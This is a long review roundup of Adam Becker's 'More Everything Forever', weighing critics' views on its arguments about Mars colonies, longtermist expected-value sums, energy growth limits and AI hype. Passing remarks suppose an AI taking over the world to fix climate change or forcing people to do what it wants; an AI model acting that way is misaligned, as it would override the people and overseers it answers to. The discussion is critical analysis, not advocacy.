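# How reviewers judged Adam Becker's "More Everything Forever"

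## The book and what it argues

Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever* (2025) is a popular book about the futures that technology billionaires promise and the movements whose ideas they draw on. Its subtitle, *AI Overlords, Space Empires, and Silicon Valley's Crusade to Control the Fate of Humanity*, suggests its tone. Becker is a science journalist in California whose first book, *What Is Real?*, was about quantum physics. He earned a PhD in computational cosmology from the University of Michigan in 2012, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Know how those tech moguls want us to go to Mars?*. Basic Books published the 384-page US hardcover on 22 April 2025 at $32. The UK edition followed on 8 May 2025 at £25, and the US paperback is due on 26 January 2027.

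In Truthdig's interview *The Mad Religion of Technological Salvation*, Becker recalls reading science fiction as a teenager and finding in it many of the ideas he now attacks, which he thought were bad but not influential. Then he moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, and billionaires began giving money to the people who held these ideas. He turned in his final edits two or three days before the US presidential election of November 2024, as he told Justin Hendrix in *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense* (2025), so he was writing about AI as it stood in 2024.

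### The promised futures

Elon Musk wants a million people living on Mars by 2050. In Becker's own summary, *Um, Yeah, We're Not Colonizing Mars*, the plan calls for a rocket launch every day for years and a colony that could survive if the supply ships stopped coming, so that humanity would have a second home after a catastrophe on Earth. Jeff Bezos prefers a trillion people in a fleet of giant cylindrical space stations, each with more room than Manhattan. The Space Review's *More Everything Forever* (2025) traces his idea to the physicist Gerard O'Neill, whose 1970s designs impressed Bezos when he was a high-school student in Florida. Naked Capitalism's *Book Review* (2025) lists both men's figures alongside the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's view that Earth alone could support 50 billion people.

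Becker reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, within four years, and expects the price of every product and service to halve every two years after that. Altman has also suggested dealing with climate change by building such a system and asking it for three things. Becker likens this to asking a genie for three wishes, an image he returns to at the end of the book.

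Becker treats all of this as one body of belief, which he names the ideology of technological salvation. It has three features.

- **Every problem is a technical problem.** In a passage that a reader posted on Goodreads' *More Everything Forever Quotes*, Becker describes the hope for an all-solving AI as "the reduction of all problems to judicious application of computer science". His reply is that nuclear weapons came from technology but nuclear war is a live danger because of geopolitics, and more intelligence would not change that.
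- **Growth never has to stop.** Population, wealth and energy use can all keep rising, and since one planet cannot hold the result, humanity must leave it. Becker traces this to a habit of treating the universe as a stock of resources, in which anything left unused is a loss.
- **Human limits can go.** Death is the main one. The body is another, for those who hope to run their minds on a computer. Becker adds legal and ethical limits to the list, because people who believe they are rescuing the species can excuse themselves a great deal on the way.

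Together, these beliefs depend almost entirely on AI. Endless growth needs space settlement, space settlement needs engineering that nobody has, and a superintelligent machine is supposed to supply that engineering. Henry Farrell, in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (2025), quotes Becker's summary: "align the AI, avert the apocalypse, and technology will handle the rest". Aligning an AI means making its goals and conduct match what people intend.

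Becker traces the ideology to mid-twentieth-century science fiction, Christian movements that expected the end of the world, and racist pseudoscience. The last claim is the most contentious. He argues that people who expect a godlike AI think of intelligence as a single quantity, more or less IQ, that a machine could increase without limit. Eugenicists used the same quantity to rank races, and Becker says the online communities that spread the AI ideas have a history of promoting those rankings too.

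### The movements and how Becker joins them

Several overlapping groups supplied the ideas. Transhumanists believe that people can and should use advanced technology to transform themselves. Singularitarians expect the Singularity, a point at which self-improving AI changes the world faster than people can follow. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge described a runaway cycle in which a machine smarter than its makers builds a smarter machine, which then builds one smarter still. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, popularized the idea in a 2005 book. He also hopes that AI will one day gather memories and replicate a human mind, an interest that grew after his father's death.

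Rationalists are a community that formed around sites such as LessWrong. They study how to reason better and have long worried about AI. Their tools include Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising the probability of a belief as evidence comes in. The book opens with Eliezer Yudkowsky, their best-known writer, who told Becker that everyone should be aiming for mansions with robot servants. He also thinks that AI will kill everyone if its builders get it wrong.

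Effective altruists use evidence and calculation to choose how to do the most good. Early on, they chose things like mosquito nets, which save lives cheaply. Some of the movement's philosophers then turned to longtermism, the view that protecting people who may live in the far future is a key moral priority. That view leads easily to a concern with existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing humanity's long-term potential.

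Becker visited the longtermists at Trajan House in Oxford, which housed several effective altruist organisations. According to Manuel Del Río Rodríguez's chapter summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, also titled *More Everything Forever* (2025), Becker interviewed the philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice*, and Anders Sandberg, a researcher who wears a medallion for cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them. Becker also discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose definition of existential risk the others use, and William MacAskill, who wrote *What We Owe the Future* and whom Becker did not interview.

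Becker knows that these people disagree with one another, but he argues that they all assume a machine far more intelligent than humans is coming and that nearly everything depends on how it turns out. Kurzweil looks forward to its arrival, while Yudkowsky dreads it. Becker also points out that the groups share websites, parties, a home in the Bay Area and funders, above all Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz finances. Farrell adds another link, describing OpenAI as a company that rationalists and longtermists founded because they thought the Singularity was near.

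Two other critics, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, had already joined these groups under a single label, TESCREAL, an acronym they coined for a bundle of seven ideologies: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropianism was a Californian strand of transhumanism from the late 1980s that prized unlimited lifespans and self-improvement. Cosmism began in nineteenth-century Russia with the hope of raising the dead and settling the heavens. Del Río Rodríguez places Becker's book in this line of criticism. Becker's emphasis is different, since he spends much of his effort on whether the promised things could physically happen.

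Becker does not consider the thinkers frauds. He told Benjamin Riley in *More Everything Forever, MORE MORE MORE!* that Yudkowsky argues in good faith and that Kurzweil is deluded but not lying. He is less sure that the billionaires are sincere, apart from Bezos, who has talked about space settlement since school.

### Implausible first, then wrong

Becker usually starts by explaining a promised future and arguing that the science does not support it. He then grants, for the sake of argument, that it could happen, and says that it would still be wrong or would still not do what its backers want.

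Becker argues that low gravity, radiation, toxic soil and the lack of air make a large settlement on Mars unworkable for the foreseeable future and perhaps for good. Even if Musk managed to build one, every colonist would depend on his company, SpaceX, for supplies. Becker thinks this is typical of the billionaires' futures, which all leave billionaires in control of everyone else.

Becker makes the same kind of argument against Altman's plan to use superintelligence to fix the climate. Nobody has shown that superintelligence is near, and Becker told Hendrix that it would not fix the climate even if it arrived tomorrow. People already have most of the technology they need but lack political agreement, and a machine could get around that only by taking over the world.

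Kurzweil plots milestones in the history of life and technology and finds that the gaps between them keep shrinking, which he reads as exponential progress toward the Singularity. Becker thinks the pattern comes from how the milestones were chosen. People know far more about the recent past than the distant past, so a list made from memory includes fewer events the further back it goes. If someone lists events from 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago, the gaps are 900 and then 90 years, and the pace seems to have risen tenfold only because of the dates they picked. Becker adds that Kurzweil's biological milestones mostly lead up to humans, as if humans were evolution's goal.

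In the fourth chapter, Becker applies both steps to longtermism, a moral theory. Longtermists multiply the chance of affecting the future by the number of people who might live in it. With a quadrillion future people at stake, changing the odds by one in a billion counts for as much as a million lives. Becker objects that nobody knows the odds that precisely, so a small change in a guess can overturn the policy advice. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in six, and he rates the danger from AI at fifty times that of global warming and nuclear weapons combined. Becker finds the AI figure "rather breathtaking" for what he calls an ill-defined hypothetical technology.

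He also uses an argument from the philosopher David Thorstad. The far future can be as large as longtermists hope only if the present is an unusually dangerous "time of perils", after which risk falls almost to zero and stays there. If the risk stayed at one in six per century, the average wait for a catastrophe would be only six centuries, and the quadrillions of future people they imagine would never be born. Thorstad sees no good evidence that the risk will fall like this. Longtermists often reply by relying on an aligned AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks), which they say would guard against every later threat.

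In the moral half of his argument, Becker calls the wish to fill the universe with people imperialist and compares utilitarianism, the theory that one should produce the greatest total good, to the time-and-motion management of factories. He also raises the Repugnant Conclusion, that if only the total counts, an enormous population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one living very well. This objection is familiar to longtermists, and many philosophers who reject all forms of utilitarianism also have trouble avoiding the conclusion. The objection does less damage to longtermism than the point about probabilities, which doesn't depend on any view about population ethics.

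Becker is firmly sceptical about AI. He thinks AGI is badly defined and, as Wendy Grossman reports in her review *More Everything Forever* (2025), a long way off at best. He also thinks there is no good evidence for the fear that a rogue AI will exterminate humanity, and that this fear takes attention from climate change, inequality and nuclear war. But he does not think that trying to build intelligent machines is foolish in itself.

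### The wealth cap

The last chapter is partly autobiographical. Becker grew up on *Star Trek* and believed going to space would solve most of the problems on Earth. He no longer believes this, and he tells readers that "there is no genie inside a computer" and that people will have to fix the world themselves.

Becker proposes capping personal wealth at $500 million. He argues that fringe philosophies thrive because billionaires pay for them, and that a society without billionaires would also be more politically stable. The Space Review notes that the cap is the only concrete proposal he offers in place of the vision he has given up.

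The wealth cap follows from the political half of the book. A reader could accept everything Becker says about Mars and still reject the cap, or doubt his physics and support it on other grounds. The cap would also address only part of the problem he describes. He told Riley that Bezos did not invent space colonies and Altman did not invent the AI that saves the world, and that such ideas hold cultural power whether or not the billionaires believe them. Taking away the billionaires' money would slow the spread of these ideas, but people would presumably still find them in science fiction.

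### Reviews and year-end lists

The dated reviews include:

- May 2025: John Kaag, *A Reality Check for Tech Oligarchs*, The Atlantic
- May 2025: Naked Capitalism
- June 2025: Farrell, Lawfare
- December 2025: Grossman, on her site net.wars
- March 2026 (date of acceptance): Milan Ćirković, *The penalty of Adams*, Journal of Posthuman Studies

Ashley Yeager reviewed the book for Science News in *Tech billionaires’ vision of an AI-dominated future is flawed*, and Dave Karpf reviewed it for his newsletter in *Book Review*. The Space Review also reviewed it, as did Publishers Weekly in *More Everything Forever*. Basic Books quotes other reviews from the New York Times, Nature, Science, New Scientist, Rolling Stone, the Boston Globe and Undark. The book's publishers say that Kirkus, Science News, Scientific American and The Conversation named it among the best of 2025.

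## Reviews in newspapers, magazines and essay sites

General critics mostly liked the book a great deal. Jennifer Szalai reviewed it for the New York Times in April 2025, and the publisher's list of praise quotes her calling it "smart and wonderfully readable" and finding "a resolute call for compassion" among its criticisms. Of the publications that review books early for booksellers and librarians, Kirkus gave it a starred review and Publishers Weekly called it a "searing takedown of the Silicon Valley set". In *Yes We Can*, published in the Dublin Review of Books, the critic recalls thinking a satire about technology billionaires was too implausible to take seriously, then reconsidering after reading Becker on the real ones.

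### Explaining bad ideas well

Dave Karpf, a political scientist, gives the most detailed account of why the book works. He starts with what he calls the Curtis Yarvin problem. Yarvin is a blogger who tells technology billionaires that they are special and should be in charge of everything. Karpf finds his ideas ridiculous at first sight and more so on close reading, but billionaires and the US vice president take Yarvin seriously, so somebody has to explain him to everyone else. Karpf says he has spent years trying to learn how to do that without boring readers or flattering Yarvin.

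Karpf thinks Becker explains the ideas of a whole set of thinkers more clearly than they often do themselves, and only then attacks the science and the reasoning. Yarvin gets only a couple of pages. Karpf says the demolition of Kurzweil is the most thorough he has seen in print, and he ranks the Mars chapter with Kelly and Zach Weinersmith's *A City on Mars*. He could assign Becker's book to his students in place of the thinkers' own writings, which he would not make them read.

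Several of these critics give weight to Becker's doctorate in astrophysics. Karpf writes that it shows, and that this is the book he would want to write if his own doctorate were in that field. Kirkus says Becker tests speculative technologies "using real science". The critic for The Listener, a New Zealand magazine whose review the NZ Herald carries, says the numbers behind the promised futures never add up. Becker's training is a good reason to trust him on radiation and distances in space, but it is less help with AI, where most of the general critics accept his scepticism without testing it much.

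The law professor Rebecca Tushnet does repeat Becker's arguments about AI. In *What Happens to a Power Fantasy Deferred?*, Tushnet (2026) picks out a joke that Becker borrows from the programmer and essayist Maciej Cegłowski. In the joke, Einstein's intelligence would not help him put an unwilling cat in a carrier and he would have to use force, so a superintelligent machine might also struggle to make people do what it wanted. But people do get cats into carriers, and they decide where most pet cats live and whether they breed. Cegłowski has a better argument, which is that human capability is spread across a whole civilisation and its culture, so comparing a machine with a single human mind leaves out most of what the machine would face. That argument would be weaker if AI systems also worked together in large numbers.

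Tushnet also likes Becker's account of why technologists enjoy the idea that the universe is a computer simulation. If it were true, he writes, software engineering would be "expertise in everything". This may well explain the idea's appeal, but it doesn't show whether the idea is right. Much of what the general critics admire in Becker is this kind of explanation.

### AI as myth

Henry Farrell, who teaches international affairs at Johns Hopkins University, builds his whole review around Becker's account of AI as myth. Farrell says Becker has little to say about AI as a working technology, such as the neural networks that scientists use to simulate protein folding and weather. By the 2000s, Vinge, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky had drawn on earlier science fiction to work out a set of hopes and fears about thinking machines. When chatbots arrived years later, people interpreted them through those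 older stories.

Farrell compares the storytellers to Renaissance alchemists, who dreamed of endless wealth, youth and life. Monarchs funded their work. The Holy Roman Emperor Rudolf II squandered his realm's money on the search for the Philosopher's Stone, which alchemists believed could turn other metals into gold and heal disease. Farrell thinks AGI now plays the same role. He cites the prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI will soon cure most forms of cancer and double the human lifespan.

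Farrell also compares Washington to the court of Elizabeth I, where John Dee claimed to have made gold from mercury and tried to talk to angels while planning English expansion across the Atlantic. He reports, from off-the-record conversations, that prominent people in the Biden administration expected something like the Singularity soon, and he says this was the main reason the United States denied China the most advanced AI chips. The Trump administration then offered Gulf states access to such chips in exchange for promises of investment. Most of this is Farrell's own addition, since Becker spends only a page or so on Washington's think tanks.

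The comparison suits Becker's history of ideas better than his forecasts. Alchemy failed, so calling AI researchers alchemists assumes that they will fail too. The origin of a belief also doesn't settle whether it is true. Farrell partly allows for this. He recalls the sociologist Max Weber's argument that Calvinists' fear of damnation drove them to accumulate the capital that modern economies needed, and he wonders whether strange beliefs about AI similarly produced models that would otherwise have looked too speculative to fund. Still, in June 2025 he doubted that current methods would lead to self-improving AGI any time soon, and said that most members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence agreed.

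Becker makes his own forecasts about AGI, and reading him purely as a historian of myth leaves those forecasts untested. Farrell (2026) reprinted the review that October in *What AI debates have to do with alchemy*. He explained in the introduction that he was too busy to write anything new, and he still called Becker's work a "great book".

### How $100 comes to equal a trillion lives

Szalai singles out a longtermist calculation in which spending $100 on AI safety does as much good as saving a trillion lives. It comes from a paper by two Oxford philosophers. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, argue that impact on the far future is the most important feature of what people do today. Their sum needs these inputs:

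- **Risk:** a 0.1% chance, over the coming century, of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as human extinction.
- **What money can do:** $1 billion of carefully targeted spending prevents 1% of those catastrophes.
- **The donation:** $100 is one ten-millionth of $1 billion.
- **The future:** 10²⁴ lives still to come, on average, which is a trillion trillion.

The first two together mean that $1 billion lowers the risk by 0.001%, or one in 100,000. A $100 donation buys one ten-millionth of that, which is a reduction of one in a trillion. A trillionth of 10²⁴ lives is a trillion lives:

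0.001 × 0.01 × 0.0000001 × 10²⁴ = 10¹²

The answer is an average over everything that might happen. The $100 almost certainly changes nothing, so its whole value comes from the tiny chance that it prevents the catastrophe. Greaves and MacAskill accept that their argument may depend on treating tiny chances of huge benefits this way, and that this assumption is controversial.

For comparison, Greaves and MacAskill use insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. On these figures, AI safety is 40 trillion times better value. They also try smaller estimates of future lives, for readers who find 10²⁴ too high. A one-in-a-billion chance that people fill the solar system gives 10¹⁸ expected lives. Without space settlement, 10 billion people per century for a million years gives 10¹⁴. They do the same calculation for work on pandemics and asteroids.

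| Lives saved per $100 | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10¹⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Bednets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

The last column applies if humanity stays on Earth, as Becker expects. AI safety still comes out 4,000 times better than bednets, so his case against space settlement does not refute the calculation. But the pandemic and asteroid work both come out worse than bednets, so only the AI example still supports strong longtermism. Greaves and MacAskill say there is "no hard quantitative evidence" to guide estimates of the value of AI safety work.

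Karpf says longtermists' probabilities are "completely made up". That is too harsh on Greaves and MacAskill's 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe, which they set well below the median answer of 5% in a survey of 352 AI researchers. The criticism is fairer for their claim that $1 billion would prevent 1% of such catastrophes, for which they cite nothing. But even with only 10¹⁴ future lives, that 1% could be almost 4,000 times too high and AI safety would still be the better use of the money.

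The room for error helps only if the money reduces the risk, though. Farrell's history of OpenAI gives some reason to doubt that it does. People worried about AI founded the organisation to make the technology safe, but it went on to build the GPT models with commercial money. Greaves and MacAskill name a lab within OpenAI among the places doing AI safety research. If the spending on balance made a catastrophe slightly more likely, the same multiplication would show a $100 donation causing an enormous loss of life.

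Tushnet prefers an objection that Becker takes from the philosopher Brian Weatherson. The Seven Years' War is about as far in the past as the year 2300 is in the future. The war affected nearly every country, yet nobody can say whether it left them better or worse off. Weatherson thinks people know even less about what will change the odds of extinction more than 250 years from now. This argument is strong against plans that work slowly and indirectly, but weaker against Greaves and MacAskill, who chose their examples partly to avoid it. Because extinction is permanent, they need to predict only whether the money prevents a catastrophe this century.

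They do need humanity to last a long time afterwards, and Thorstad's argument about the time of perils is a far stronger objection to that. If the total risk stayed at Ord's one in six per century, humanity could expect to last six more centuries, which at 10 billion lives per century gives only 60 billion lives. With Greaves and MacAskill's other numbers unchanged, $100 spent on AI safety would then save 0.06 of a life, only a little more than twice what $100 spent on bednets saves.

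Longtermists and their critics debate these questions in the same books. *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) includes the Greaves and MacAskill paper and a chapter by Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden, *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* Alexandrie and Eden conclude that it is not in standard population models.

### Does Becker go too far?

Becker himself calls the book a polemic. In a passage Tushnet quotes, he says billionaires are the reason it is not "a quirky tour of wacky ideas". Most of the general critics enjoyed the tone. The Listener's critic admires Becker's "exasperated contempt", and Tushnet opens by calling the book a tour of the "dumb things" that rich white men in Silicon Valley believe. Her enthusiasm is to be expected, since she was writing for The Journal of Things We Like (Lots).

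Kaag, a philosopher, had more doubts about the book in his review for The Atlantic. In extracts collected by the site Book Marks, he says Becker is at his sharpest on longtermism and describes him as a sober realist trying to cut through delusion. But he finds the prose predictable at times, asks whether the argument "occasionally goes too far", and says that most technologists are not as "blithe or blinkered" as Becker sometimes seems to suggest.

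The publisher quotes Kaag calling the book "a call to clear-eyed humanism" and "a much-needed reality check", but leaves out his doubts. This isn't misleading, because Kaag's verdict is favourable. The publisher also omits some of his best praise, that the book is at times "a valuable meditation" on the stories people tell about progress.

Kaag is probably right about most technologists. Becker's main characters are billionaires, philosophers and famous writers, who don't represent most people who build software. Farrell likes the book more than Kaag does, but he also distinguishes founders, who may have to avoid understanding a criticism to raise their next round of funding, from ordinary engineers, who face fewer such temptations. He adds that most people in the community Becker describes are not unusually hypocritical. This hardly weakens Becker's political argument, which is about the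 people with the money, but it does make his portraits a poor guide to what a typical programmer believes.

### Guilt by association

David Kordahl, in 3 Quarks Daily, accuses Becker of arguing by guilt by association. If he is right, Becker is using the bad reputation of some people in the book to discredit others who merely know them or share a funder with them. Kordahl also objects to a footnote on TESCREAL, Gebru and Torres's label for a bundle of seven ideologies.

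There is good evidence that the groups belong together in some sense. Farrell notes that Musk was a crucial early backer of OpenAI, and that some of its key staff left to found Anthropic. He traces the groups' ideas to Vinge's Singularity, which inspired both rationalists and longtermists. He also cites work by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, who found that effective altruists built up the field of AI safety around the problem of alignment. Farrell concludes that a single "monocultural community" has largely captured the debate about AI.

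Becker did not invent these connections. Greaves and MacAskill, two leading longtermists, had already put them in print in a 2021 paper, four years before his book. They listed Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Ord, Musk and Altman together as people concerned about advanced AI. Their examples of organisations doing AI safety research included Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute and labs within OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and they named Open Philanthropy as the only major foundation with a focus on the subject.

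But Greaves and MacAskill's list of worried people also includes Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher. The survey that gave a median risk of 5% covered AI researchers, not just rationalists or effective altruists. Concern about AI had spread well beyond the groups Becker describes by then, so a history of those groups can't explain all of it, let alone show that it is mistaken.

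The grouping is therefore useful if Becker wants to explain how a few unusual ideas came to influence so much money, because shared funders and friendships are the evidence he needs. But they don't show whether AI is dangerous or whether future people matter. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay critical of the label, takes a similar view, granting that the concept is at its best when used to point out the philosophy behind Silicon Valley's conversations about AI, gene selection and biosecurity.

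Reviewers also loosened the grouping when they repeated it. Karpf lists eight TESCREAL ideologies because he adds effective accelerationism, whose followers want to build AI as fast as possible and bitterly oppose people like Yudkowsky. The Listener's critic writes that effective altruism can end up in "useless eaters" territory, a phrase the Nazis used for disabled people. Becker's own argument about eugenics is narrower, and concerns the idea of intelligence as a single quantity and the online communities that promoted racial rankings. "Useless eaters" is a terrible description of a movement that began by buying mosquito nets for poor countries, and it shows the harm guilt by association can do even when the original author is more careful.

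Kordahl quotes Becker's argument that energy use cannot grow forever, but complains that Becker offers no vision to replace the ones he attacks. Becker admits this at the end of The Listener's review, saying, "I can't offer a specific future as an alternative", and warning readers against anyone who claims to know the one good path for humanity. This is a reasonable answer about Mars, since nobody needs a rival plan to point out that a colony would fail. It is less satisfying when Becker wants society to spend its money differently, because he then needs to say what should come first, and he does little more than name problems such as climate change and inequality. Worth's *The Risks of Silicon Valley's Grand Visions* supplements Becker with *Post-Growth*, in which Tim Jackson criticises the pursuit of endless expansion.

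## Reviews by science outlets and technical specialists

The science press liked the book about as much as the newspapers did, and most of its reviewers repeated Becker's scientific claims without testing them. Alex Gomez-Marin, of Miguel Hernández University and the Spanish research council CSIC, reviewed it in Science on 18 April 2025, four days before US publication. In extracts printed by the publisher, Basic Books, he calls it "a timely and informed wake-up call" and hopes it will help reduce the billionaires' power. Another extract quotes New Scientist's critic, who found it "disturbing and important". Publishers choose such extracts to sell books, and these don't help readers judge whether the physics is right.

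Ashley Yeager, in Science News, concentrates on AI. She recounts that Becker asked ChatGPT whether the Great Wall of China is the only artificial structure visible from Spain, and it answered that people in Spain could also see the Eiffel Tower and the skyscrapers of Dubai. Becker expects such errors to continue until an AI understands how words relate to the things they stand for, and he warns that training models on web pages full of chatbot output could make them produce nonsense. Yeager finds the book convincing but checks neither claim, and she does not address the energy argument. One wrong answer from 2024 or earlier is weak evidence about what later models would get wrong.

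Dan Falk covers much more of the science in his review for Undark. He reports Becker's doubts about Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. Gordon Moore estimated in 2010 that the doubling would stop within 10 or 20 years. Kurzweil compares exponential growth to lily pads that keep doubling until they suddenly cover a pond, and Becker replies that the growth ends once the pond is full. Falk agrees, but he doesn't ask how much this matters for AI. A company that can't fit twice as many transistors on a chip can still buy twice as many chips, so the end of Moore's law would make progress more expensive before making it impossible.

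The reviewers who did test parts of the book mostly had a background in the technologies it attacks.

### Living on Mars

Almost all of these reviewers accept Becker's case against a city on Mars. The air pressure there is less than 1% of that at sea level on Earth, low enough for body heat to boil water. Kenneth Silber's *Facing Space-Based Reality* (Splice Today, 2025) quotes Becker's description of an astronaut whose saliva boils off the tongue during asphyxiation. The thin air and lack of a global magnetic field also let in radiation. The soil contains perchlorates, salts that interfere with the thyroid, and fine dust would get into suits and living quarters.

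Engineers have at least partial answers to these problems. Settlers could pressurise their homes, wash off the dust and bury the homes under enough soil to stop most of the radiation. Silber, who has been fascinated by space all his life and accepts Becker's case "with glumness", points out that the settlers would then rarely see the sky.

Gravity on Mars is 38% of Earth's, which is a harder problem because no shield or filter can change it. Nobody knows whether a pregnancy would go normally there or whether a child would grow up healthy, and a colony that couldn't raise children would need a constant supply of adults.

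The strongest objection to Musk's plan is that a Mars colony would depend on supplies from Earth, since Musk himself said the colony must survive if the ships stop coming. *We're Not Going to Colonize Mars*, in the books newsletter The Biblioracle, centers on this objection. To survive alone, the colony would need enough people to run an advanced industrial society. Settlers would need machines to breathe, and they would have to make their own spare parts, medicines and computer chips, as well as the factories that produce them. Nobody has built a self-sufficient town even in Antarctica, which has air and water. Becker writes that Mars "would make Antarctica look like Tahiti", and even The Space Review's critic, who objects to much else in the chapter, thinks this may be an understatement.

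Musk has suggested melting Mars's ice caps with nuclear weapons to thicken its atmosphere and make the planet more like Earth. Becker replies that the caps don't hold nearly enough frozen gas for that, and says Musk repeated the claim after scientists corrected him.

Becker also attacks the idea of Mars as a backup for humanity. Mammals survived the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and none could survive unprotected on Mars today, so Earth would still be a better place to live than Mars after such an impact. This is a very good argument because it doesn't depend on a forecast about technology. It works less well for an engineered pandemic, where distance protects people, but an isolated settlement on Earth would give much of the same protection at a tiny fraction of the cost.

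### Four centuries of energy growth

Becker's most mathematical argument is about growth. As Falk reports it, if energy use keeps rising at its current rate, people will need more energy than sunlight brings to Earth long before they need the Sun's entire output, in 1,350 years. A little over a millennium after that, they will need the output of every star in the Milky Way.

The calculation starts from world energy use of 12 terawatts (a terawatt is a trillion watts) and a growth rate of 2.3% a year, which is close to a tenfold rise every century. American energy use has grown faster than that, at about 2.9% a year since 1650. After *t* years, energy use in terawatts is:

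P(t) = 12 × 1.023ᵗ

About 174,000 terawatts of sunlight arrive at Earth. The planet reflects 30% of it, which leaves about 122,000 terawatts for the surface and the air. Setting P(t) equal to that and solving for *t* gives:

t = ln(122,000 ÷ 12) ÷ ln(1.023) ≈ 406 years

The same formula gives the dates for other limits.

| Energy source | Terawatts | Years until demand reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panels on all land, 20% efficient | 7,000 | 280 |
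| All the sunlight Earth absorbs | 122,000 | 406 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10¹⁴ | 1,367 |
| 100 billion stars like the Sun | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2,481 |

Rounding the growth to exactly tenfold per century changes 1,367 years to Becker's 1,350. The dates depend mostly on the growth rate. Halving it would move the limit set by Earth's sunlight from about 400 years away to about 800, while starting from 20 terawatts would bring each date forward by only 22 years and doubling the supply would delay each by only 30.

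Fusion power would not avoid the limit, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. If people generated 122,000 terawatts on Earth from a source other than sunlight, the planet would have to lose twice as much heat. A warm body radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so Earth's absolute temperature would have to rise by a factor of 2^¼, or about 19%. The average surface temperature would go from roughly 15°C to roughly 70°C.

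Energy use on Earth can't grow at anything like this rate for more than a few centuries. Leaving Earth wouldn't sustain the growth for long. After 2,481 years it would require the energy of every star in the Milky Way, which is about 100,000 light years across, so nobody could reach most of those stars in time, even at the speed of light.

This is a strong reply to Bezos, who warns that humanity will stagnate if it stays on Earth. Even if people left and captured all of the Sun's light, growth would have to stop in less than a thousand more years. Without this point, the 400-year figure would help Bezos, since it gives people a reason to leave.

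The calculation shows only that settling space can't keep exponential growth going, not that people can't settle space. A trillion people could live in space stations on a steady supply of energy, if somebody could build the stations. The calculation also gives no reason to expect growth to stop this century and has no bearing on whether AI will be powerful.

It doesn't directly limit economic growth either. *Can Economic Growth Last?* (2011), a post on the physics blog Do the Math, notes that the world economy has grown by about 5% a year since 1950, faster than energy use. Part of the difference comes from efficiency, and the rest from activities that don't depend directly on energy. The post warns that fifty years of this doesn't guarantee it will continue. Once energy use levelled off, the economy could grow only by getting ever more value from the same amount of energy. Physics limits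 how efficient a motor or a furnace can be, but it is much less clear what limits the value of a song or a medical discovery.

### The mass driver and the word "never"

The Space Review's critic examines the space chapter more closely than any other reviewer and begins with the mass driver, a long track of electromagnets for launching material off the Moon. O'Neill needed one because his space stations were too heavy to launch from Earth. Escaping the Moon's gravity takes less than a twentieth of the energy per kilogram needed to escape Earth's, and an electric launcher would need no rocket fuel. Becker writes of the "failure of O'Neill's mass driver" and says the technology it depended on didn't work out.

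The critic replies that the mass driver has not failed, since nobody has built one at any scale. It was meant for the Moon and the asteroids, a point Becker mentions only in parentheses. The critic blames the lack of space settlements on estimates that were far too optimistic about cost and difficulty, and on the Space Shuttle, which never provided the cheap launches its planners had promised.

The critic is right about the history, and Becker's mistake affects more than this one passage. In his own summary of the book, Becker says later work showed the 1970s plans to be unworkable, but an untried machine is no evidence of that. The critic's explanation is also more hopeful than Becker's, because cheaper rockets should help if expensive launches were a large part of the problem. A Silicon Valley chip designer complains in *More Everything Forever by Adam Becker (2025)*, a review on a personal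 blog, that Becker overlooks the reusable rockets space enthusiasts have already produced.

Still, the correction barely weakens Becker's conclusion that nobody will live in O'Neill's cylinders soon. The chip designer took part in MIT's work on lunar mass drivers but finds Becker convincing when he argues that space colonies are centuries away. The Space Review's critic had just attended the 2025 conference of the National Space Society, which grew out of a movement with the slogan "L5 in '95". Its enthusiasts hoped to be living by 1995 at L5, a point in the Moon's orbit where a station could stay in a stable position. At the 2025 conference, student groups gave most of the talks about space settlements.

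In another argument, Becker grants that a mass driver might work but says it would be dangerous. Silber reports his warning that anyone who could launch Moon rocks to build space stations could also drop them on any city on Earth.

The critic also complains that Becker confuses what people can't do now with what they can never do. Building a city on Mars, the critic argues, may be like trying to build an F-35 fighter jet in 1925. The complaint is a little unfair to Becker. He writes in the sentence the critic quotes that a large Martian city "probably isn't possible", and elsewhere he says "maybe not ever". But he drops this caution at the end of the book, where he writes, "We aren't leaving Earth."

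Becker needs only the cautious version of his argument to rebut Musk, because the goal of a million people on Mars by 2050 is hopeless if the problems take even a century to solve. The objection is much more serious for his case against longtermism. Greaves and MacAskill still calculated a benefit of a million lives per $100 when they assumed only a one-in-a-billion chance that people fill the solar system. To rebut that with arguments about space, Becker would have to show that settlement is nearly impossible even over millions of years, and a list of today's obstacles can't show that. Some of the obstacles on Mars also don't apply to Bezos's stations, which could spin to imitate Earth's gravity. Becker's argument against the stations is that they would be difficult and dangerous to build.

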